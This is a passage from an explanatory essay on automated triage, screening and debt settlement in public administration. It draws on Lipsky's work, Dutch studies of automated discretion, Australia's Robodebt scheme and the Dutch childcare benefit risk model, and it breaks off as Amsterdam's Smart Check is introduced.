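# Automating triage, screening, scheduling and settlement in public institutions

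## How public institutions process cases, and the claim to be tested

Public institutions do much of their work one case at a time, whether the case is a welfare claim, a visa application or a charge before a court. Most cases reach a formal decision, an act that grants, refuses, penalises or ends something for a person and that the person can normally appeal. The other steps in handling a case are intermediate. Agencies sort cases into groups that get different treatment, speed or scrutiny (triage). They choose which cases to check and which to let pass (screening), and decide when and in what order to handle cases (scheduling). Staff prepare the file that the deciding official will read. Settlement closes a case by calculating, agreeing or collecting a sum, usually without a hearing.

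Public institutions began using computers to process cases in the 1960s, and the software now ranges from simple calculation rules to language models. Public debate about automation in government tends to focus on formal yes-or-no decisions made by computer. A rival view is that most of the danger lies in the intermediate steps, which affect far more people and which people can seldom appeal. Whether that view is right depends on facts about particular systems and on exactly what the claim is.

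### One claim, from application to appeal

Dana Holt is an invented claimant. She works irregular shifts in a warehouse, has one child, and applies for an income benefit when her hours fall.

The application is an online form with one box for monthly earnings. Holt enters last month's figure, which overtime had raised, and the agency's software fills in the rest from tax and population registers. This is already file preparation, though no official has looked at the claim, and the record everyone will later rely on contains a misleading number.

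Overnight, a triage rule sends claims from people with steady wages to a fast track and claims from people with irregular wages to a manual queue. A neighbour of Holt's who applied the same afternoon is put on the fast track and paid in four days. Holt's claim goes to the manual queue, where a screening model gives every claim a risk score. Holt, who has moved house twice in a year, scores above the cut-off. Her case becomes a referral, meaning a case passed to a human official because a rule or model selected it. The official writes to ask for six months of bank statements within fourteen days and holds payment in the meantime. Her papers are in order, which makes her a false positive, but she has lost a day's pay collecting them. If she had missed the letter, the agency would have closed her claim without anyone checking whether she was poor.

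At the scheduling stage, cleared claims rejoin the queue at the back, so Holt waits six more weeks, falls behind on the rent and borrows at a high rate. A caseworker with twelve minutes for the file then opens a one-page summary that a language model produced from forty pages of documents. The summary leaves out one of those documents, the employer's letter explaining the overtime.

On the fifty-eighth day the caseworker formally awards Holt a rate that is a third too low. Holt learns from the letter that she may appeal this decision, though she had no right to appeal anything that happened in the previous eight weeks.

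Settlement follows some months later, when a program compares awards with tax records, calculates an overpayment that Holt does not owe, and starts deducting it from her monthly benefit. She can appeal against the deduction only if her country's law counts it as a decision. Her appeal against the original award has to wait for a hearing date, which is again a matter of scheduling. When the case is heard, she wins, and the tribunal corrects the rate and orders arrears. It has no power to compensate her for the lost wages or the interest on the loan, or to remove the risk flag, which stays on her record.

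### Rationing by queue and routine

Most of what happened to Holt could have happened in an office without computers. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky first presented the standard explanation in a conference paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), and developed it in a book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Both works are about street-level bureaucrats, the front-line public workers, such as caseworkers, teachers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion to choose between lawful courses of action.

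These workers never have enough time. Legal aid lawyers in Lipsky's account might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively work for only about a dozen. An observer in one criminal court found that 72% of cases took a minute or less. Lipsky thought more staff would not solve the problem, because demand rises to meet supply. He compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew new drivers until the old congestion returned.

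Workers in public institutions develop routines. They sort people into types and learn which questions to skip. Each shortcut is small, but citizens experience the law only through them, and Lipsky concluded that such routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Even if a legislature promises help to everyone in need, people get only the help that the routines allow.

*Rationing Services*, the seventh chapter of Lipsky's book, describes how an office can limit demand without refusing anyone. It can make people spend money on fares, lose wages, wait, struggle to understand the procedure, or endure humiliation. A queue looks fair but favours people who can more easily spare the time. In one legal aid programme, about 40% of eligible clients given an appointment for the following week did not keep it, though Lipsky admits that some of their problems may have gone away by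 then.

His best evidence of intent comes from New York. In 1969 the city's Budget Bureau drew up ways to save close to $100 million on welfare, including closing seven outreach centres, partly to build up the "maximum legal backlog" and so lengthen the average wait from two weeks to a month. In 1976 new administrative controls halved the acceptance rate for new applicants and ended 18,000 cases a month. Half of the people who lost their benefit had missed a recertification appointment, left a questionnaire unanswered or failed to verify school attendance. Each of these closures was formally a decision, although nobody had made a finding about need.

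Lipsky's material is American, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and much of it consists of examples rather than measurements. But it shows that queues and paperwork harmed people before software did, so an automated step has to be compared with the manual step it replaced, and some automated steps will come out better. Lipsky also describes a feedback loop that matters for software trained on past cases. Police who watch one group more closely arrest more of its members, and the arrests then seem to justify the watching.

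### From the street to the screen to the system

In 1980 Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how two Dutch agencies went a long way towards handing such decisions to machines over the following years.

Officials at one student grants agency once knew many of the students personally and judged each one's need. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for a degree. Officials routinely gave women smaller grants than men because, they reasoned, women could sew their own clothes. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store data and print letters. But automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s an official did little more than press a button to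 accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data. The agency was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles cases and discretion has moved to the people who design it.

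Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge made the final decision. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate, a central agency sent a fixed penalty, and no official judged the case unless the driver appealed. At first, the penalty notice did not include the agency's telephone number.

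Bovens and Zouridis think that automation shifts discretion to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who have to pick a definition for every vague term in a statute. The student grant system was built on one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected. A designer's odd interpretation affects everyone, not just one caseworker's clients. They also see a real gain, because the software is not influenced by the car outside the window. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that legal quality rose when expert systems fully supported a decision, and that most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the half-automated office may be the worst of the three arrangements. Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias, the tendency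 to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and experiments with officials have since tested it.

Both of their cases, the grant and the fine, concern automated formal decisions. Their later revision, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), gives more attention to intermediate steps and looks at Dutch child benefit and income tax. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of child benefit cases. Officials handled the rest, either because of a possible fraud risk or because a case had international aspects and the database lacked the information. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns each year, and fraud-risk rules selected the rest for an official. Those officials keep their discretion only over the cases that the software passes to them.

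The revision also adds data analysts and engineers to the people who hold discretion. Analysts search the records for patterns and suggest whom to check, whom to nudge and which debts are worth pursuing. Engineers decide which agencies' systems to connect. The tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to run means-tested schemes, so a mistake made in one office can affect decisions in another. Mistakes are also hard to remove. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff could not delete the code for a decision that the agency had withdrawn and could only add a note that it was wrong. Ministers and top managers still have to approve each new application or link. The chapter leaves to further research how much control this gives them in practice.

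Other research suggests that discretion has shifted less uniformly. Jorna and Wagenaar's Dutch research from 2007 found that front-line staff in such agencies kept their discretion, but the computer system hid it. Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026) reviewed 21 empirical studies and found no uniform direction of change. Officials lost the most discretion in employment services and kept the most in policing, but the policing result comes from a single study, so the ranking deserves little weight.

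Discretion can lie in a default setting, where it is easy to overlook, as an example from Finland shows. A national agency, Kela, took over basic social assistance in 2017 and processes applications without meeting the applicant. Under the law as it stood before February 2026, Kela could cut the benefit of someone who refused work by up to 20% the first time, for at most two months at a time, and only if the cut was not unreasonable for that person. Tuomola and Saikkonen, in *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (2026), compared successive versions of Kela's guidelines. The 2018 version stated that the reduced amount would be copied by default into subsequent decisions. The default could therefore prolong a penalty that, under the law, depended on individual judgement. By August 2023, Kela had dropped the instructions implying a continuous reduction.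 Because the study covers documents and not practice, it does not show how many people had their benefit cut for longer than lawmakers intended.

### Rules, risk models and language models

Three kinds of software do this work, and they go wrong differently.

A fixed rule has an if-then form, such as "if the child turns six, change the amount." The same facts always give the same result, so a mistaken rule affects everyone who meets its conditions. That makes the damage widespread, but it should also make the fault easy to find. In old systems, however, it can be hard to find. In both of the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the administrative process around them.

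A trained risk model starts from past cases whose outcome the agency knows. A statistical program finds the features that went with the outcome and uses them to score each new case, and someone at the agency chooses the score above which a case gets attention. The model can label nearly all cases correctly and still mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 claims contain a fault, and the model catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 1,600 faulty claims and 4,900 sound ones. It labels about 95% of all claims correctly, but about three in four of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Lipsky's trap also applies if the past cases came from checks that already fell on some groups more than others.

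Language models generate text, so agencies can use them to summarise a file, draft a letter or answer an official's questions about a document. They need not produce a score or have a cut-off that an auditor could inspect. They typically err by omitting or inventing details in otherwise fluent prose, and may summarise the same file differently on a second run. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, are fairly hopeful about such tools because an official can question the output, refine it and leave a record of doing so. They also warn that staff may rely too much on AI recommendations and that discretion may move to less visible places. Their paper is conceptual and does not show how common these possibilities are.

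The kind of software is separate from its place in the process. Putri and Syahrina use a four-position scale by the researcher Boos, in which software may prepare information for an official, suggest a decision that the official must approve, carry out a decision unless the official intervenes, or replace the official altogether. The second position is what people usually mean by a human in the loop, where a person must act before a system's output takes effect. Holt's summary belongs in the first position, which counts as not automated at all because the caseworker keeps full control. The scale is a reasonable measure of how close software is to the formal decision, but it poorly captures how the software affected Holt.

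### What the claim says, and how to test it

The weakest form of the claim is that intermediate steps can hurt or help people whatever the formal decision is. What happened in New York in 1976 is enough to establish this. The comparative form is that automated intermediate steps cause more harm than automated formal decisions. Some would conclude from this that oversight is aimed at the wrong place, because appeals, audits and duties to give reasons mostly apply to the formal decision.

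The comparison needs a common measure, and a rough one will do:

harm = cases × error rate × loss per error × share of errors never corrected

The figures below are invented. The unit of loss is arbitrary; think of 1 as a wasted afternoon.

| Tool | Cases | Error rate | Loss per error | Never corrected | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal decision | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Screening | 1,000,000 | 2% | 1 | 90% | 18,000 |
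| Formal decision, heavier loss | 2,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 50% | 50,000 |

The screening tool is more accurate, and each of its mistakes does a hundredth as much harm as a wrong formal decision. It still does more than three times as much harm overall, because it runs on 500 times as many cases and people rarely get its errors corrected. If the loss from a wrong formal decision were 1,000, something like losing a home, the formal decision tool would do more harm. The two tools do equal harm at a loss of 360. The comparison therefore depends on the number of cases, the error rate, the loss per error and the share of errors corrected. Someone has to find these four numbers, or at least estimate them roughly.

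The comparison alone does not support the conclusion about oversight, since formal decisions may do less harm precisely because people can appeal them. If removing appeals left 90% of the errors in the first row standing, harm would rise from 5,000 to 9,000. A low figure in that row could therefore show that oversight works. The conclusion is more defensible as a claim about where to spend the next hour of an auditor's time. If that hour raised the share of screening errors corrected from 10% to 50%, harm in the second row would fall by 8,000, which is more than the total harm from the formal-decision tool in the first row. This argument also needs evidence that screening errors are as easy to find and correct as wrong decisions, and they may not be.

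The formula is crude in other ways. It treats a corrected error as harmless, although Holt won her appeal and still paid the interest. It weighs the sum of thousands of wasted afternoons against a few ruined lives, which many people would refuse to do. "Error" is hard to define for a place in a queue, because there may be no correct place to compare it with. One mistake can also pass through several steps, as the overtime figure did, so its harm should be counted only at the step that introduced it.

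Exact values will seldom be available. Four questions get at the same quantities from the record of a particular case:

1. Which step did the agency automate? The answer largely fixes how many people the system reached, and whether they had anything to appeal.
2. What changed for the person? A delay, an interview, a lost payment and a detention are very different losses, and some people gain from a faster track.
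3. How long did the error go unnoticed? A faulty rule that runs for three years reaches more people than one that runs for a week, and the early victims may by then have paid, moved or given up.
4. Who could have corrected it? It may have been the claimant, a caseworker, a manager, a designer or a court, and that person needed to know about the error as well as have the power to act.

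## Robodebt: automated debt calculation and recovery in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government told about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients that they owed it money, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The government later admitted that it had no legal basis for these demands. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme through Centrelink, its benefits agency, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. The debt calculation was a fixed rule that divided a person's earnings by a number of fortnights, and it did not use artificial intelligence.

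### Checking earnings before and after July 2015

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings to Centrelink every two weeks. Employers separately report wages to the tax office, and could give the whole financial year as the period worked even if the job had lasted three months.

The department had compared these two sets of records for years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reports that the department used to pick about 20,000 files a year with the largest gaps between the records and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply more exact payment records. After this investigation, the department might raise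 a debt.

Under Robodebt, when the tax office's income figure did not match what a recipient had reported, the department sent them the figure and told them to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, sent too little evidence or agreed with the figure, the program spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated anything paid above that amount as a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty. The department collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and using private debt collectors.

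The burden of proof was now on recipients, who had to document what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department had legal powers to get records from employers, but it now left this to recipients, who had no such powers.

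People who replied to the department could be harmed as much as those who did not. A person who logged on might see the right employer and the right annual total, and confirm both. The department did not warn them that it would then average the total and raise a debt.

The scheme also made it difficult to ask for help. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. They wrote to former recipients at whatever address was still on file. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaged income. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

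### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of the year and draws a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works until the end of the year. She has reported everything correctly. This example uses simplified benefit rates, under which she loses 60 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$150 in a fortnight.

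| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | A$40 | No claim |

Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. The calculated overpayment in each of the first 13 fortnights is:

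0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510

Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$6,630, although she was entitled to all of the A$7,150 she received. If the department adds the 10% penalty, it demands A$7,293, which is more than it paid her.

If her employer had reported the correct dates, the program would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights after she stopped claiming, and she would have had no debt. The rule also gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year, but it fails for people whose work starts, stops or varies. Benefits are calculated by the fortnight largely to serve these people.

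### The sums, and what the Royal Commission found

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) put the unlawfully asserted debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. On average, it demanded roughly A$4,070 from each person who received a debt and took roughly A$1,970 from each person who paid.

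Some of these people had been overpaid, and the government argued in court that it could keep what it had collected from them. The totals do not separate them from people who owed nothing, so the number of cases and the sums are well documented, but the share of debts that were for the wrong amount is not. The legal fault is clearer, because Murphy declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person had earned at a steady rate.

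The Royal Commission found further legal problems. The department worded its letters as though people had to reply, but did not use any of the statutory powers that would have required them to. To charge the penalty, it needed proof that someone had failed to report a change in income, but it seems to have assumed this whenever averaging produced a debt. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even people who did owe something could not find out how much or why.

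Staff had to run a system that did not work properly. The department launched the full online version in September 2016 without evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on users. It went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 notifications a week. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Compliance officers struggled with it too, and had instructions to send recipients back to the website. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programs and give them a proper way to report problems.

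By Christmas 2016 newspapers were carrying many reports of debts that were plainly wrong. Some people first heard of theirs from a debt collector. There were reports of families already short of money receiving demands over the holidays, and of a young man's suicide. A bereaved mother later told Murphy's court that her son had killed himself after a demand for money that she said he did not owe. The Commission concluded that the scheme had made many people "feel like criminals", and that evidence of welfare fraud was minuscule.

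### Why tribunal defeats did not stop the scheme

Robodebt was automated settlement, but each debt notice was also a decision that people could appeal. Many of those who did appeal won. Unemployed workers in Michigan could likewise appeal automated findings of fraud against them.

Recipients could challenge a debt in the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Murphy counted about 29 tribunal decisions up to 30 May 2017 that rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five detailed rulings against the scheme on 8 March 2017. According to a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Royal Commission counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal faulted averaging.

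A tribunal ruling settled only the case in front of it. A recipient who won had no reason to appeal, and the department did not appeal either, although it disagreed with the reasoning and wanted to keep using averaging, and its own litigation principles required it to consider whether an important point of law needed clarifying. It followed the tribunal's order for that recipient, usually by getting other evidence and recalculating the debt, and continued to average other recipients' income.

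An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier and could then have reached a court, whose judgment would have bound the department in later cases. It would also have made the dispute public. First-tier rulings were unpublished, so people with the same problem could not look up earlier results. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the Royal Commission found the absence of appeals "shielded" the Department of Social Services from adverse publicity.

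The law required the head of that department to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy, which in practice depended on someone reading them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read a 2017 ruling that robodebts were unenforceable. She told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a fair point about workload, but it hardly excuses missing a ruling that threatened the whole scheme.

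Losing cases without appealing cost the agency little. It received 424 adverse decisions, about one for every thousand of the 433,000 people whose debts were calculated by income averaging. If the debts in those cases were of average size, cancelling all of them would have cost around A$1.7 million, while the scheme asserted more than A$1.7 billion. An agency that concedes strong challenges and never appeals can keep applying a faulty rule to everyone who does not complain.

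The department also tried to avoid a ruling in the Federal Court. When a recipient named Masterton brought a case in 2019, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not prove the debt. Rather than argue the point and get a ruling, the department recalculated the debt to zero and hoped the case would end. The lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged data was insufficient without evidence of steady earnings over exactly the right period. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged data alone. Days later it consented to a declaration in a second case, *Amato*, that the debt was invalid.

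In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies and does not have to wait for a test case, asked whether the rule was lawful. The Department of Social Services first gave him a new internal opinion supporting averaging as a last resort, and withheld a 2014 opinion that had raised doubts. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion but falsely said the scheme had since changed to address those doubts. In his April 2017 report, he criticised the scheme's technical faults but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available. Ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

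### Refunds, settlements and investigations

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel 470,000 debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* gives the same figure. The class action, begun in November 2019, continued until the parties settled on the first day of the trial in November 2020. Justice Murphy approved a payment of A$112 million in June 2021. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

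The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members applied in September 2024 to appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was illegal or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland described this as the largest class action settlement in Australian history (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*).

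The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Legal and administrative costs could bring the new total to A$548.5 million, according to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). People who lost money to the government because of an averaged debt can generally get A$1,750 without further proof. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand for payment caused them a loss. Anyone who thinks they suffered more can ask for an individual assessment and could get up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death. About 125,000 people had registered by the time of the approval, according to the public broadcaster SBS. The judge expected the fixed payments to be complete by February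 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began.

Some of those affected will get nothing. People who answered the first letter with payslips remain excluded if the department then calculated their debts from those payslips, because those debts were lawful. People who proved that they owed nothing were never in the class, which covers only people against whom the department asserted a debt. The Commission thought that clearing their names had been stressful and time-consuming. The process led to no formal decision, so they had nothing to appeal.

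The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter, which the government released only in March 2026, as the World Socialist Web Site (2026) reported. That month the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who was social services minister in 2015, and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. They made their findings on the balance of probabilities. They did not refer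 Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

Reform has been uneven. In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted, fully or in principle, all of the Royal Commission's recommendations, which it counted as 56. The anti-corruption investigators noted in 2026 that the budget process and agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman had already changed. The Royal Commission had also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with published business rules that outside experts could check, and a body to audit automated decisions. In March 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for such a framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). To address the hidden tribunal rulings, the Royal Commission recommended that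 the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security decisions that matter for law or policy.

### Whether the fault lay with ministers or with the calculation

There is a strong case that Robodebt was a failure of ministers and senior officials in which the software hardly mattered. The government elected in 2013 wanted savings, and in January 2015 Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials designed Robodebt in that climate as a budget measure, the largest part of a package they expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

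In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging, and officials had written that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had apparently reversed. Anti-corruption investigators later found that he had not acted corruptly, which is a separate issue from whether he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

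In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise a debt when a person did not respond. This is the best evidence that the unlawful rule did not depend on automation. A better program would have applied the same rule with fewer technical faults.

But senior decision-makers could hardly have promised those savings without automating the calculation. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of about 20,000 reviews a year, reviewing them all would have taken 43 years. From September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 notifications a week. The Royal Commission found that moving the process online, with as little staff time as possible, was critical to the predicted savings. The proposal was worth taking to Cabinet partly because the calculation promised to be cheap.

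The new procedure also removed the step where an official was likely to discover the mistake. An officer who learned from the employer's payment records that the woman in the example started work in January could not sensibly demand A$6,630 for the months before. With averaging as the default, the department could raise the debt without any official knowing when she had worked.

The online system saved much less labour than its designers had hoped, and it failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The number of debts stayed high because the department raised a debt whenever a letter went unanswered, a rule that enough clerks could have applied by hand. The decisions of ministers and senior officials explain why the scheme began and why it lasted until 2019, but they do not by themselves explain its size. Over the same four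 years and four months, the old procedure would have produced about 87,000 reviews, and in the disputed cases an officer would have asked the employer for payment records before raising a debt.

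## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

While Robodebt automated the calculation of debts, the Dutch tax authority used software at an earlier step, to choose which benefit claims its staff would check. Its risk model became the best-known part of a scandal in which the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, puts the number of parents accused at nearly 35,000 over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants.

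One of the parents, a social work student named Leysner, had three children under six when she received a tax bill of more than €100,000. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the ordeal lasted nine years. She became depressed, and she and the children's father separated.

### How the tax authority chose claims to check

The model covered childcare benefit and housing benefit. The finance ministry explained how it worked in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

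Staff built the model in 2013 from claims that officials had already checked by hand and found to be correct or incorrect. The program selected indicators that separated the two groups and gave more weight to those that separated them better. For childcare benefit, these indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. A small parental contribution to the childcare costs often counted heavily, because officials had found more errors in such claims.

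From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran the model every month before it paid out. The agency's main computer system prepared a draft decision on each new or changed claim, and the model gave the draft a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The agency then referred the highest-scoring claims to officials, as many as they had time to check. Whether a claim was referred could therefore depend on how busy the officials were that month.

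The officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the referral. This probably protected claimants from automation bias, since officials could not defer to a score they had not seen. But it also meant they could not notice when a claim had scored highly for a bad reason, or tell the claimant what had prompted the check.

If an official found something wrong, they asked the claimant for documents. New claimants waited a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment. The ministry admitted this delay could get them into financial trouble. People who already had the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. When documents did not arrive, or the agency failed to record them properly, it wrongly adjusted the benefit.

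The agency used the results of these checks as new training examples. It also added some randomly chosen claims, which should have weakened the feedback loop that Lipsky described among police. But random selection could not fix the labels. If officials marked a claim as incorrect because the claimant had not answered a letter, the model could learn to pick out people who had trouble with paperwork.

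### How nationality entered the score

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received a higher score. Dual nationals counted as Dutch. The ministry said it included the indicator because there was a fraud case involving Bulgarians while the model was being built, and because in staff's experience people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes in their applications. A deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019, when it had lost most of its predictive value.

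The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The agency had not needed this information because less intrusive methods were available. The authority later fined the agency (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

Dropping nationality as an indicator earlier would not have solved the problem. A 2022 analysis found that another indicator, based on the age of a person's citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect, presumably because immigrants get their number later in life than people born in the country. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such a feature a proxy, meaning that it looks neutral but is correlated with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. The ministry found that people who were single, lived in cities, lacked Dutch nationality or had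 a family income below €20,000 were overrepresented among the claims with the highest scores. This was partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International has described the model's role in two ways. *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as a result of the flagging system. *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty's Q&A on the same research, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

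The official figures fit the second description better. The benefits agency's study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected almost 93,000 claims, about 67,000 for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. They came from just over 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were also recognised victims of the scandal. If there were 35,000 victims, the model selected roughly one in six of them, and this overlap does not prove that being selected caused them harm.

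Much of the financial damage came from the way the agency read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the agency treated them as having no right to the benefit and reclaimed all of it for the year. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own contribution could owe €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so appealing was of little use to parents whose only argument was that the rule was disproportionate.

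The agency also looked for fraud without the model. From 2013 a special team pursued childminding agencies that it suspected of helping clients to cheat, and stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used those agencies. The benefits agency also selected parents with large benefits for checks, assuming that large sums carried a greater risk of error.

The agency's study used that last group to test whether officials had been harsher towards people selected by the model. Staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed a sample of 600 childcare claims from each group, supervised by two professors. Officials had treated the two groups similarly, and where treatment differed, the model's group was often treated slightly better. But in the sample, both groups were treated poorly. In the model's group, 221 requests for documents got no reply or an incomplete one, and officials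 sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases. In the comparison group, they sent 14 reminders for 197 such requests. When officials didn't send a reminder, the next step was to cut or stop the benefit.

The housing comparison failed because officials had often checked the people in the comparison group recently and had little left to ask them. The study also does not examine whether the selection was fair. Even if officials treat everyone they check equally harshly, a biased model still decides who gets checked.

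Overall, officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of the cases the model selected. This share overstates how often the model found real errors, because some corrections followed from lost documents or from the strict reading of the law. Claimants lodged 3,700 objections and 334 appeals, about four for every hundred claims selected. That low rate is weak evidence that the decisions were right.

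A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy was much more critical of the model in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht*. It found that the agency had no statistically relevant risk indicators, had not corrected for bias, and had spread unlawfully processed data and risk scores. The agency had also treated a high risk of a mistake as a high risk of fraud, although it had built the model to find mistakes.

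At the end of 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim of the scandal. Four years later, it had not decided whether to compensate people for having been selected by the model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own screening model in 2019, the year the national model went out of use. The city wanted to avoid a second scandal, and its existing procedure had problems. A caseworker read each application for social assistance and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Failing to catch an overpayment also hurt people, since they had to pay the money back.

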